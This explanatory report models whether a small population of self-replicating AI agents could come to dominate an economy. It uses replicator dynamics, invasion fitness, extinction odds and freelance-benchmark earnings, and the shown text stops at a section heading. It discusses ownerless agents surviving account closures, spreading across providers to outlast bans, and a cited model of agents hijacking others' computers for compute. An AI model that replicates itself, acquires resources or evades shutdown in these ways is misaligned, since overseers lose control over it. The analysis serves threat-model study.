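# Can a tiny population of self-replicating AI grow to dominate an economy?

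## What is being asked, and what would count as dominating an economy?

An AI agent is a program that can plan and carry out long tasks with little human supervision. Most agents in 2026 run on large language models, and firms use them to write software or answer customers. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey chapter for economists, treats them as possible participants in markets, dealing with people and with each other. An agent that can sell its work can in principle pay for the computing power it runs on, and if it earns more than that, it can pay for a second copy of itself. The question is whether a population of such agents could grow from almost nothing to hold most of an economy. It might instead die out, or grow for decades without ever mattering much.

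A population that holds one millionth of the world's computing power for AI would have the equivalent of 16 to 20 Nvidia H100s, a standard data-centre chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the chips sold by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, with perhaps 16 million of them running. The world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so the population would draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as a few electric ovens.

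The rent is harder to estimate. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while the stock of chips it used rose from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to about 1.7 million. That is very roughly $15,000 per chip per year, or $240,000 for sixteen chips, and a small customer would probably pay more. If the agents earn $300,000 in a year from programming jobs, they have $60,000 left after rent, which is enough to rent four more chips and increase the population by a quarter.

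Growing by a quarter in a year would please a small business. But Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so an AI population that grew by a quarter that year would have ended it with well under half its initial share. A population can grow while its share shrinks, and most of the confusion about this subject comes from treating the two kinds of growth as the same.

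### What a copy is

In this report, a replicating AI population is a set of AI agents whose earnings or output go into creating and running more copies of the same agents. A copy is one running instance, made up of the model's weights (the file of numbers that training produces), the instructions and notes that steer it, and whatever accounts, passwords and funds it needs to work. Duplicating the file costs almost nothing, but running a copy costs money because it occupies chips and uses electricity.

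Some agents would not hold the weights themselves. They would pay a model's provider for each use, so a new copy would be little more than a new set of instructions and another account. This is cheap, but the provider could cut off every copy, a shared shock that would make them all fail together. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, note more generally that instances of one AI lineage may share weights, training infrastructure and computing resources, and so may fail together.

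Copies also need customers. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in a chapter on agents as market participants, envision agents that can obtain computing power, communicate, send and receive money, and use the internet. These abilities would let an agent enter a marketplace, but would not guarantee more demand for what it sells. Two copies bidding for the same job earn no more in total than one would have earned alone.

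On a cloud provider's books, a replicating population of AI agents looks much like a firm that rents more chips because business is good. But the firm's owners can pay themselves a dividend from the surplus, hire people, or replace their agents with a competitor's model next quarter. In a replicating population, the surplus buys more of the same agents, and each new copy inherits the rule for spending it that way. Copying does not always increase output. If twice as many copies run on the same sixteen chips, each works at about half the speed, and total output is roughly unchanged.

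### Three kinds of population

It matters a good deal who, if anyone, stands behind the agents.

An independent AI population is one that no person or firm owns or directs. It may have begun as somebody's project or inside a company, but it now earns its own income and pays its own bills. A cloud provider can close its accounts and a payment company can freeze its money, and without legal standing it has no obvious way to contest either.

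A second population spreads because firms buy it. It is part of company-run AI, the systems that firms own, pay for and deploy, and it replicates when its output is used to make or promote more AI of the same kind. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models this case with machines that firms buy and that turn part of their output into more machines. Every machine has an owner who could switch it off, but this kind of machine can still spread because each purchase looks profitable to the buyer.

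Other agents could legally own money, chips or shares in companies. If nobody directed them, they would also be independent, but courts would protect their holdings, and they could save and lend over decades. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), the economist Anton Korinek describes two ways machines might gain control of resources. They could accumulate resources within the system of property rights by being more productive or more patient, or extract them outside that system through superior intelligence or force. Korinek gives the computer virus as an example of the second.

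Evidence about one of these populations often doesn't apply to another. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That is good evidence of how fast firms will adopt a model they like, but hardly any evidence that agents with no owner could find someone to house their chips.

### Where the question comes from

The version with human buyers is the oldest. *Darwin Among the Machines*, Samuel Butler's letter of June 1863 to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, suggested that usefulness to man does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. Butler expected machines to end up with "the real supremacy over the world", and he proposed destroying all of them immediately to prevent it. He was less sure whether they would ever reproduce without help. He wrote that their reproduction would always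 remain in human hands, but a few lines later he allowed that they might develop reproductive organs, since people had an interest in giving them some.

In *Artificial Life*, the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1991) predicted that a new class of organisms, designed by people but able to reproduce and evolve on their own, was likely to appear within fifty to a hundred years. They expected this to happen "for economic reasons" whether or not scientists pursued it. Their best example of a tiny start was a NASA study of machines that would mine aluminium on the Moon and build copies of themselves from what they mined. According to the study, 100 metric tons of equipment would be enough to begin. Farmer and Belin also noted that the computer viruses of the time fell far short of such organisms, since programmers still had to create them and make most of the changes by which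 they evolved.

Economists came to the question later. Korinek's 2018 framework treats people and machines symmetrically. Both consume goods to maintain and multiply themselves, supply work in return, and depend on something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. More machines leave fewer resources for people if the machines are not very productive, but at higher productivity they can support a larger human population. Korinek also argues that an economy containing only machines is feasible. Ely and Szentes's model was in circulation by October 2023, when Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduced its abstract. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) brought the evolutionary argument to a wider audience.

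Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became METR, tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without help, and found it ineffective at doing so. Lo and Zhao argue that some of the conditions for evolution are now present in a looser sense, because model lineages replicate when companies deploy them or when developers train new models on the outputs of old ones, and these lineages compete for computing power and capital.

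### A share of what?

Whether a population of self-replicating AI dominates an economy can depend on how its share is measured. Four measures are in common use: the number of agents, computing power, income and wealth. The table compares them in an invented economy of one million people and 200,000 company-run agents, alongside an independent population of three million copies, each a small model that runs for a few minutes a day. The figures are invented because nobody seems to have good measurements of what agents earn on their own account.

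| Measure | Whole economy | Replicating population | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, human and AI | 4.2 million | 3 million | 71% |
| Computing power | 10,000 chips | 100 chips | 1% |
| Income per year | $50 billion | $2 million | 0.004% |
| Wealth | $250 billion | $500,000 | 0.0002% |

This population already dominates by head-count, but its total income is about that of forty people on average pay. Income here means what the copies earn before paying for chips. This seems the fair comparison, because workers' wages are also counted before subtracting the cost of their food. At $15,000 a chip, three quarters of the copies' income goes on chip rent.

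The number of agents therefore deserves very little weight, especially since anyone can raise it by splitting the same work among more copies. Axios' *The bot population bomb* quotes the investor Rohit Krishnan's guess that meaningful use of agents would quickly bring a trillion of them, which would be more than 99 percent of the combined total of AI agents and the world's eight billion people. According to the same article, swarms of agents are expensive to run, and the costs will exceed the value unless early users can show that the tools are useful to everyone else.

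Computing power is a better measure because it limits how much work the copies can do, but it has to be defined as either chips owned or chips used. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the AI computing power in operation, and rented most of what it used. A population of agents could likewise become a very large user of chips while owning none. Wealth is the wrong measure for the population that firms buy, because everything it produces belongs to its owners. A sensible measure for that population is the share of all machines, or of all computing power, that runs the type of AI under discussion.

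Whether agents dominate also depends on which economy is measured. They might do most of the work on one freelance website and still earn too little to be noticeable in world income. Even a single computer can be treated as a very small economy. In Core Wars, a game Farmer and Belin describe, hackers write programs that fight over a computer's memory, and a successful program dominates by copying itself until it fills most of that memory.

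### Four ways it can end

Dominance means holding more than half of the stated total. The other outcomes are extinction, negligible persistence and lasting coexistence at a limited share.

Extinction means that no copy is running and nobody starts one again. A stored file of weights does not count as survival, though it makes extinction easier to reverse than it is for an animal species.

Negligible persistence is survival with a share that stays tiny or shrinks. For example, if the programming agents from the opening case kept growing by a quarter each year while the world's computing power kept tripling, in five years they would go from 16 chips to about 49. That could look like success, but their share would fall to about one eightieth of the original millionth. Five more years of tripling is only an assumption, and Epoch AI points out that nothing guarantees such growth in spending after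 2026.

In lasting coexistence at a limited share, the population at first grows faster than the rest of the economy. Its share of income then levels off at, say, 3 percent, and from then on it grows only as fast as everything else. An invasion, meaning a sustained rise in share from a very small start, can end this way or in dominance. Showing that a tiny population would gain share at first therefore does not show that it would take over.

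The climb to dominance can also be slow. Epoch AI considers a case where OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share reaches about 80 percent within five years. A population that started with one millionth of the world total and had the same growth advantage would need about 46 years to reach half.

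None of this determines what happens to people. Lo and Zhao use "coexistence" to mean that both humans and AI survive, so a world in which people lived on while an AI population took 95 percent of all income would count as coexistence in their terms and as dominance by the definition above. Butler imagined much the same outcome, in which people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off than before. In Lo and Zhao's model, however, the human population shrinks to zero under some conditions.

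### What economics borrows from biology

Evolutionary economists study firms and technologies somewhat as biologists study varieties of a plant. They sort them into types, and the members of a type share whatever they pass on when they multiply. For AI agents, that would be the weights, the instructions, and the rule for what to do with spare money. A type's growth rate is the number of copies it adds in a period, minus the number that stop, divided by the number already running. Selection is the resulting change in each type's share of the population. A type gains share only if it grows faster than the average, so it can lose share even while its numbers rise. Biologists express this rule as the replicator equation.

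An agent does not have to want to multiply for its copies to spread. Other things being equal, an agent that spends its surplus on copies of itself will become more common than one that saves it, whatever purpose each serves. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) applies the same reasoning to firms that use intelligent machines. Competition between the firms leads them to pursue growth and retained earnings, without any programmer having to choose that as a goal.

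The comparison with biology has limits. We can measure the growth rate of bacteria in a warm broth in an afternoon and expect the same rate the next day, but the growth rate of an AI population depends on rents and on what customers will pay, both of which may change as the population grows. Growth depended on resources even in early computer experiments. In VENUS, a modified Core Wars that Farmer and Belin describe, each part of the memory received resources at a steady rate, and a program could run only where it had enough of them. When the supply rate made the memory a jungle rather than a desert, simple programs that copied themselves appeared without anyone having written them.

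## When does a rare population's share of the economy rise?

In the simplest case, the AI population and the rest of the economy each grow at a fixed rate. Real growth rates change with rents and demand, but the fixed case gives the basic rule and makes these complications easier to follow.

Let N be the AI population's part of a total, such as computing power or income, and let R be the rest. The population's share, x, is N/(N + R). Suppose N grows at rate g and R at rate r, both compounding continuously. A continuous rate of 0.02 is very close to 2 percent growth a year, but the gap between the continuous rate and the annual percentage increase widens at higher rates. A continuous rate of 1 multiplies a quantity by 2.72 in a year, and tripling every year is a continuous rate of 1.10.

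A share grows at the population's own rate minus the growth rate of the total. The total grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by share, which is xg + (1 − x)r. Subtracting this from g leaves (1 − x)(g − r). That is the proportional growth of the share, so multiplying by x gives the change in the share itself:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g − r)

This is the replicator equation for two groups. Whether the share rises or falls depends only on the sign of g − r, the population's growth advantage. The factor x(1 − x) affects the speed, and it is tiny when the share is tiny. If the advantage is 1 per year, a population with half the total gains share at a rate of 25 percentage points a year, while one with a millionth of the total gains 0.0001 percentage points a year.

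The odds, x/(1 − x), equal N/R. Because N grows at rate g and R at rate r, the odds grow at rate g − r, and their natural logarithm rises in a straight line with that slope. On an ordinary chart, the share would look flat for years and then rise steeply, even though g − r had stayed the same.

Two measurements of a population's share are therefore enough for a rough estimate. If the share rose from one millionth to three millionths in a year, the population's advantage was about 1.1 per year. If that advantage stayed constant, the population would reach half of the total a little under 13 years after the first measurement. A third measurement would help show whether the advantage is changing.

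### From one millionth to one half

The natural log of the odds is −13.8 at a share of one millionth and zero at a share of one half. The number of years it takes to grow from the first share to the second is 13.8 divided by the annual growth advantage.

| Growth advantage per year | Example | Years to 1% | Years to 50% | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Population grows 5% a year, the rest 3% | 460 | 690 | 920 |
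| 0.29 | Population quadruples yearly, the rest triples | 32 | 48 | 64 |
| 1 | Population gains on the rest by a factor of 2.72 a year | 9.2 | 13.8 | 18.4 |
| 2.05 | Population doubles every four months, the rest grows 3% a year | 4.5 | 6.7 | 9.0 |

(The earlier example of quadrupling against tripling gave 46 years instead of 48, because there the world total tripled, including the population itself. While a population is rare the distinction hardly matters.)

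If a population starts with a millionth of the total, two thirds of the time it takes to reach one half passes before it reaches 1 percent. Starting with a billionth instead would lengthen the time to reach one half by only 50 percent, whereas halving the population's advantage would double it.

These times all assume that the advantage never changes, so they are not forecasts. The fastest case involves about twenty doublings. Sixteen chips doubling every four months for 6.7 years would become about 19 million, roughly the number of H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Someone would have to make those chips, and the population would have to find customers for what it produced.

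### The invasion test

Biologists have a more general version of this comparison, which also covers populations whose growth varies from year to year. *How Should We Define 'Fitness' for General Ecological Scenarios?* (Metz, Nisbet and Geritz, 1992) considers a few mutants entering a large resident population. While the mutants are rare, they have no noticeable effect on their surroundings, so the residents and outside forces such as the weather determine the conditions they face. The mutants' fitness is their long-run growth rate under those conditions, which is the change in the logarithm of their numbers over a very long period, divided by the length of the period. If it is positive, the mutants can spread, provided that bad luck doesn't wipe them out early on.

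Zero is the right benchmark when the residents have settled down, because their long-run growth rate is then zero. But an economy usually keeps growing, so we need to compare the two long-run growth rates, as Metz and colleagues do for cases where both types may be growing. An AI population's invasion growth rate is its growth rate while rare minus the growth rate of the economy around it. If this is positive, the population invades.

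Whether a population's share rises depends on which total it is measured against. The programming agents from the opening example fell far short of the growth needed to raise their share of computing power. But if their earnings grew by 25 percent in the same year, while the world economy grew by 3 percent, their share of income rose.

Metz and colleagues also consider a stable population that is limited by a single food resource and whose members have more offspring when food is denser. They show that mutants that can persist on less food can always invade it. Similarly, if competition has pushed the price of a service down to what existing suppliers need to break even, an agent that can break even at a lower price has a surplus from the first day, which it can spend on another copy.

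Evolutionary economists have long reasoned about firms this way. In Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's theory, firms follow routines, and those with profitable routines expand at the expense of others. Stan Metcalfe modeled market shares with the replicator equation, so that firms with below-average costs gain share. In both cases growth depends on reinvestment, so an efficient firm whose owners take out all the profit need not gain share. A replicating AI population reinvests by making more copies of itself, but how much it can reinvest depends on its costs and earnings.

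*Fitness* (Metz, 2006) lists clonal reproduction and an environment with no long-lasting trend among the conditions for a general definition of invasion fitness. AI agents meet the first condition better than most animals do, because a copied file of weights is effectively a clone. They meet the second much less well, because chip prices and the quality of competing models have strong trends. An invasion growth rate measured this year may therefore be a poor guide to next year's. A population of AI agents can pass the biological test in the months after a new model appears and fail it once competitors have caught up.

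### Growing when rare and growing when common

The invasion test gives the value of g − r at a share close to zero. The population can reach dominance only if g − r stays positive at every share up to one half. g − r can change along the way because of what biologists call frequency dependence, a change in a type's growth rate caused by a change in its own share.

Suppose two AI populations each start with one millionth of an economy's income and an advantage of 1. One can do almost any office work. The other does a kind of bookkeeping that accounts for 3 percent of all income, and its advantage falls steadily to zero as its share approaches that limit. After seven years, each has about a tenth of a percent of income. After another seven, the general population has more than half, while the bookkeeping population has leveled off just below 3 percent. Measuring their growth in the early years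 would not have revealed this difference, but knowing what work the agents were selling might have.

Complete replacement has a further condition. According to Metz and colleagues, a mutant will replace the residents, except in very contrived cases, if it grows when rare and the residents shrink when they are rare. Suppose an AI population earned 99 percent of all income, but firms run by people then began to regain share, perhaps because some customers prefer to deal with a person. The AI population could not replace those firms, but it could still dominate, for instance by settling at 80 percent of income.

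Ecologists use the term mutual invasibility when each of two competitors grows when rare. *Permanence via invasion graphs* traces the idea through several decades of work on pairs of species, in which mutual invasibility implies that the pair coexists. Conclusions are harder to draw with more species. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022) argues that mutual invasibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for coexistence, though invasion growth rates are still a useful guide. The same caution applies to an economy, which contains many kinds of firm and many kinds of AI.

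Experiments on bacteria show that a population can grow quickly when rare without taking over. *Characterizing a stable five-species microbial community* reports experiments in which each of five species started out rare among every combination of the others. The newcomer could invade in 71 of 75 combinations. Some newcomers had a relative growth rate above 4, where 1 would mean no advantage, but the five species live together stably. Someone who saw only the first days of such an invasion might have predicted that the newcomer would drive out the rest.

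A positive invasion growth rate does not guarantee survival. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* describes a species with a positive rate as able to escape extinction "at least in the short term".

### Bad luck at the start

A growth rate is an average, so it is a poor predictor of what happens to a population of one. A single agent may lose its only customer in the first week, even if agents like it usually prosper.

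The standard model for this is a birth-death process. Each copy creates new copies at an average rate b per year and stops running at an average rate d, independently of the others. Let q be the probability that the descendants of one copy eventually all disappear. The first thing to happen to the copy is either that it stops, with probability d/(b + d), or that it creates another copy, with probability b/(b + d). In the latter case there are two copies, and both lines must die out, which has probability q². Hence:

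q = d/(b + d) + q² × b/(b + d)

The solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b. When b is no larger than d, extinction is certain. When b is larger, the population goes extinct with probability d/b and establishes itself with probability 1 − d/b.

If b is 1.1 and d is 1, the population grows on average by about a tenth each year, but a single copy has only a 9 percent chance of founding a lasting line. With more founders, the population dies out only if every line fails, so the probability of extinction is d/b raised to the power of the number of founders, a formula that *Cell Population Growth Kinetics in the Presence of Stochastic Heterogeneity* applies to dividing cells. Ten unrelated copies have a 61 percent chance of founding at least one lasting line, and a hundred have a chance of more than 99.99 percent.

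High turnover makes a small population more likely to die out, even if its average growth rate stays the same. If the birth rate b is 0.2 and the death rate d is 0.1, the population grows at a rate of 0.1, and a single copy has a 50 percent chance of founding a lasting population. If b is 10.1 and d is 10, the growth rate is the same but the chance is 1 percent. An agent that must win a new contract every month is therefore in a much worse position than one with a three-year contract, even if both earn the same on average.

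In *Quantifying invasibility*, Pande, Tsubery and Shnerb (2022) make a related criticism of using mean growth rates in ecology. A rare species' mean growth rate can rise while its chance of becoming established falls. They propose formulas that include both the mean and the variance of growth.

A population that survives may still gain share very slowly. With b at 1.1 and d at 1, in an economy growing 3 percent a year, a lineage that survived its early years would need almost two centuries to grow from one millionth of the economy to one half. Chance loss is also less of an obstacle if people keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 9 percent chance of surviving, eight attempts are enough to make at least one success more likely than not.

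### A minimum viable size

In the birth-death process, each copy earns enough to cover its costs from the start. But some costs do not depend on the number of copies. A population may need a security system or a way to handle disputes with customers, and these cost about the same for ten copies as for a thousand.

In the opening example, sixteen chips earned $60,000 a year more than their rent, or $3,750 per chip. Now add a fixed cost of $30,000 a year. If all the remaining surplus goes on renting more chips at $15,000 each, the annual growth rate of a population with n chips is:

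0.25 − 2/n

At eight chips, growth is zero. A population of four loses about one chip in the first year, and the decline speeds up because fewer chips are left to cover the fixed cost. Growth is 12.5 percent at sixteen chips and nearly 24 percent at 160. Larger populations approach, but never reach, the 25 percent growth they would have with no fixed cost.

To gain share, the population must pass a second, higher threshold. In an economy growing at 3 percent a year, it needs just over nine chips to keep up, and in one growing at 20 percent, it needs forty. If the total grows faster than 25 percent a year, as computing power has, no population is large enough to keep up.

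*The spread of non‐native species* describes a critical density below which a population shrinks even in surroundings that would otherwise suit it, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect. Fixed costs or cooperation could create a similar threshold for AI agents. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model an independent AI population that gets computing power by breaking into other people's systems instead of renting it. In each period, the population loses some fraction of its members, and if its attempt to break in succeeds, it gains new members in proportion to its size. When agents work alone, the chance of success does not depend on how many there are, so the population grows if the individual agents are capable enough and otherwise declines. When they share discoveries, a larger group succeeds more often. The population can then have a critical size, below which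 it shrinks and above which it grows, even if individual agents are no more capable.

Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy model and do not claim that any existing population is near such a threshold. They also assume that vulnerable computers never become scarce and that a larger population is no easier to detect. If either assumption were false, a large population would grow more slowly and might stop growing. Still, the argument is a good reason to distrust a test on a dozen agents as evidence about ten thousand.

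A population facing a threshold of this kind fails the invasion test when it is extremely rare, but would gain share if it began somewhat larger. Frequency dependence that sets in late complicates the test in the opposite direction. Whether the population grows then depends on whether someone pays for the start. An investor who covered the bills for a year could take an AI population from four chips to forty, after which it would no longer need help. Without a backer, the same fixed cost could wipe it out. Gene drives, which are genetic constructs that pass to more than their normal share of offspring, can face a similar threshold. *The Spatial Spread and the Persistence of Gene Drives* models some that spread only if people release enough of them.

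### Shocks that hit every copy at once

The calculation for a hundred founders assumed that they were unrelated. A hundred agents that all depend on one provider are not.

Suppose a population doubles in a good month and falls to 40 percent of its size in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. One good month and one bad month, in either order, turn 100 copies into 80. The typical monthly growth factor is the geometric mean of 2 and 0.4, which is about 0.89. Over a year with six good months and six bad ones, the population falls to about a quarter of its original size, even though the arithmetic mean of the two factors, 1.2, would suggest growth of 20 percent a month.

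The average of 1.2 is still correct. After ten years, the population's expected size is about three billion times its starting size, but there is only about a 6 percent chance that it has grown at all. A few extremely lucky histories account for nearly all of the expected size. Lewontin and Cohen pointed out in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment* (1969) that a population's expected size can grow without limit even as its probability of extinction approaches one.

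These shocks are so damaging because all the copies share them. If each copy had good and bad months independently, then in a large population about half would double and half would shrink in any given month, and the population would grow by about 20 percent. Even modest separation helps. If the population runs half of its copies with each of two providers whose good and bad months are independent, and restores the equal split every month, the geometric mean rises from 0.89 to about 1.04 without any improvement in the individual copies. A population that was shrinking by a tenth each month now grows by almost 4 percent.

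The survival formula for independent founders can fail when founders share an environment, as simulations in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito, 2025) show. In one case, populations start with 100 individuals, who average 0.76 offspring in bad generations and 1.16 in good ones, and about a third of generations are bad. Only about three quarters of these populations last for 100 generations, which does not match the formula. The formula does match the simulations when each founder has its own history of good and bad times.

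Okabe and colleagues also show that the geometric mean does not fully predict survival. When they held it at 0.95, a level at which every population eventually dies out, populations with more variable growth were more likely to be alive after 100 generations, because some of them had a run of good luck that delayed extinction. This matters less for share than for survival, since a population headed for extinction does not usually come to dominate anything. But an observer could easily mistake such a run for a lasting advantage.

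When growth is subject to shocks, g and r in the invasion test must be the long-run averages of logarithmic growth for the AI population and the rest of the economy. Lo and Zhao apply this rule to competing AI lineages. Over many generations, the log of the lineages' relative size changes at a rate approaching the difference between their expected logarithmic growth rates. A shock that reduces everyone by the same proportion therefore cancels out. A power shortage that halves both the AI population and the rest of the economy leaves the population's share unchanged, while a provider's ban on only the population's accounts reduces its share by about the same proportion as its size. A population of sixteen copies might not recover from either shock.

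## What sets the growth rate of AI copies that pay their own way?

The birth-death model treated b, the rate at which each copy creates new ones, as an input. When copies pay their own way, b depends on how much they earn and how much another copy costs.

Suppose there are N copies. Each takes in v dollars a month on average and costs c dollars a month to run, so together they have N(v − c) dollars left over. They put a fraction s of this into new copies, and the rest goes to savings, taxes or a developer. If it costs k dollars to start a copy, they can start Ns(v − c)/k of them. Over the same month a fraction d of the existing copies stop running, perhaps because a host closes their accounts or they can no longer pay the rent. The monthly growth rate is the number of new copies minus the number lost, divided by N:

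g = s(v − c)/k − d

The first term is b, measured per month. N has dropped out of the formula, so the population grows exponentially while the other five quantities stay constant. They won't stay constant forever, because v will usually fall as more copies look for work, but the formula describes growth reasonably well while the population is tiny.

At $1 an hour for computing power, running one copy continuously costs about $730 a month. Suppose each copy earns 10 percent more than this and spends the remaining $73 on starting new copies. If a new copy costs $730 to start, the population grows by 10 percent a month. If it costs $7,300, the population grows by 1 percent a month. If 5 percent of the copies also stop running each month, the first population still grows by 5 percent a month, or 80 percent a year. The second shrinks by 4 percent a month and loses nearly two fifths of its copies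 in a year, even though they earn just as much. A population that starts with a single copy has an even chance of lasting indefinitely in the first case and no chance in the second.

The cost of starting a copy, k, therefore matters as much as the profit margin. It covers everything the population must spend before the new copy can support itself, including deposits and rent while the copy looks for customers. A copy that takes ten months to find its first paying work costs $7,300 in rent alone.

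The programming agents in the opening example earned a quarter more than their rent and paid for each new chip a year in advance. This made k a full year's rent, so they grew by 25 percent a year. If they could rent by the month, and each new chip had paying work from the first day, k would be one month's rent. The same margin would then give growth of 25 percent a month, or nearly fifteenfold in a year, much faster than the tripling of the world's AI computing power. A population with an ordinary profit margin could then gain share quickly, but it would also need nearly fifteen times as many customers by the end of the year.

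### Is earning the price of a chip enough?

In the 2024 post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA supposes that a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models, costs $1 an hour. He writes that once an AI can earn $1 an hour continuously and without help, there is "something like an exponential process".

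At exactly $1 an hour, v equals c and nothing is left for new copies, so the growth rate is −d. With losses of 5 percent a month, a hundred copies decline exponentially to 54 after a year and about five after five years. A population that only breaks even can hold steady only if no copy is ever lost for another reason.

A copy must earn c + dk/s for the population to stay the same size, and c + (d + r)k/s for the population to keep its share of the economy, where r is the economy's monthly growth rate. The table gives the required hourly earnings when a copy costs $1 an hour to run, 5 percent of copies stop each month, and the population reinvests its whole surplus.

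| What the population achieves | New copy costs $730 | New copy costs $7,300 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its numbers steady | $1.05 | $1.50 |
| Keeps its share of an economy growing 3% a year | $1.05 | $1.52 |
| Keeps its share of computing power that triples every year | $1.15 | $2.46 |

If copies are cheap to start, Segerie's threshold is only a few cents too low, and a model improvement large enough to take agents to $1 might well take them past $1.05 too. If copies are expensive to start, the threshold is far too low.

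He also expects the number of copies to level off, and he worries mainly about an AI that nobody can get rid of, like an endemic virus. One reason he gives is that people could download the model and launch it again. Such relaunches can sustain a population even if each copy only breaks even. Suppose enthusiasts pay to start ten copies a month, each copy then just covers its costs, and 5 percent of copies stop each month. The population rises towards 200, where ten copies start and ten stop each month. It persists, but its size depends on the enthusiasts' budget, and its share of the economy shrinks as the economy grows.

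*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions close to the formula. An agent funds itself when its expected revenue at least covers its operating cost, which is made up of running the model, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees, and waste from failures and retries. A lineage of agents persists when new instances start faster than existing ones are taken down. The paper states the conditions separately, but a population that lives on its earnings pays for new instances out of its surplus, so agents that only break even cannot meet the second condition.

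One reply to the objection that agents will never earn enough is that an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow field, or only some of the time. This seems right for survival. A copy that rents computing power by the hour can switch most of it off when there is no work, so both v and c fall. Its survival then depends on its average profit over good and bad periods, and on having enough savings to last through the bad ones. But an idle copy earns no surplus, so idle time slows growth.

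Qu and colleagues also describe several ways to divide the money. Each copy might keep its own wallet, all copies might share one with the developer, or each might keep its own and pay the developer a cut of its surplus. They expect the arrangements that pay developers to come first. A cut reduces s. If the developer took half the surplus of the population that was growing by 5 percent a month, that population would stop growing. With a shared wallet, the developer could also stop growth by withdrawing the money, so the population would hardly be independent.

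### What agents earn from freelance work

The best public evidence on v comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on jobs taken from the freelance market. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects from 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work. Human judges compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

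The best AI agents completed fewer than 3 percent of the projects in the test when *Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced it. Within about eight months, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent, its Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 6.3 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

The same results allow a rough comparison of pay and cost. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the total value of the projects at $144,000, an average of $600 each. For this comparison, we assume that an agent is equally likely to succeed at cheap and expensive projects, and that clients pay in full for acceptable work and nothing otherwise.

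| Model | Success rate | Expected pay per attempt | Spending cap | Surplus at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 | −$12 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 | −$55 |

The model that completes the most projects does worst here because its cap is three times as high. This calculation probably underestimates all the models, since the testers chose the caps so that most projects would finish without reaching them. If Fable 5 spent $80 on a typical project, it would make a profit of $15.

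An agent could also do much better by choosing its jobs. If it accepted only those it could finish, it would earn $600 for at most $150 of computing. But current agents judge such work poorly. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge from a frontier model and adjusted its strictness to match human verdicts on earlier models. The automated judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans accepted 6.25 percent. So at least 65 percent of the work it approved would have disappointed a client. The testers also found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work.

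Other considerations suggest that the table overstates expected pay. A minority of large projects pull the average up to $600. Scale AI, which helped develop the test, gives a median of $200 for about 11.5 hours of human work. At $200 a project, Fable 5's expected pay falls to $32. The test also gives the agent a clear brief and all the files. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that tasks of this kind are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI can do a whole profession. A freelancer also has to find clients and agree on a price, and one who fails at five jobs out of six will soon have trouble finding more.

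Still, v could rise far above c. The median project pays a person about $17 an hour. An agent that could do such work reliably for a dollar or two an hour would have a margin of many hundreds of percent, and even an expensive new copy would pay for itself quickly. But clients might not keep paying human prices for long, since firms can offer the same work with the same models.

Direct reports of agents' earnings are scarce. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post by someone who built an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention that MiniMax, a model developer, reports a running cost of roughly $1 an hour for one of its models. These figures come from different systems, so a growth rate calculated from them is only illustrative. A week at $1 an hour costs $168, which would leave a surplus of $32, or 19 percent of the running cost. If each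 new copy cost one month's rent, the population would grow by 19 percent a month before losses. At $1.20 an hour, the surplus would be gone. One good week also does not show that a second agent with another 2,000 posts would find as many readers.

Some agents already hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, and Spore.fun has let such agents reproduce and compete. According to Qu and colleagues, most of them rely on a single source of income, typically selling joke cryptocurrencies called meme coins. They add that some agents may earn more from illicit work than from honest work, although the income available from scams is also limited. As of April 2026, they knew of no agent that met their full definition of self-sovereign.

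### Agents that run shops

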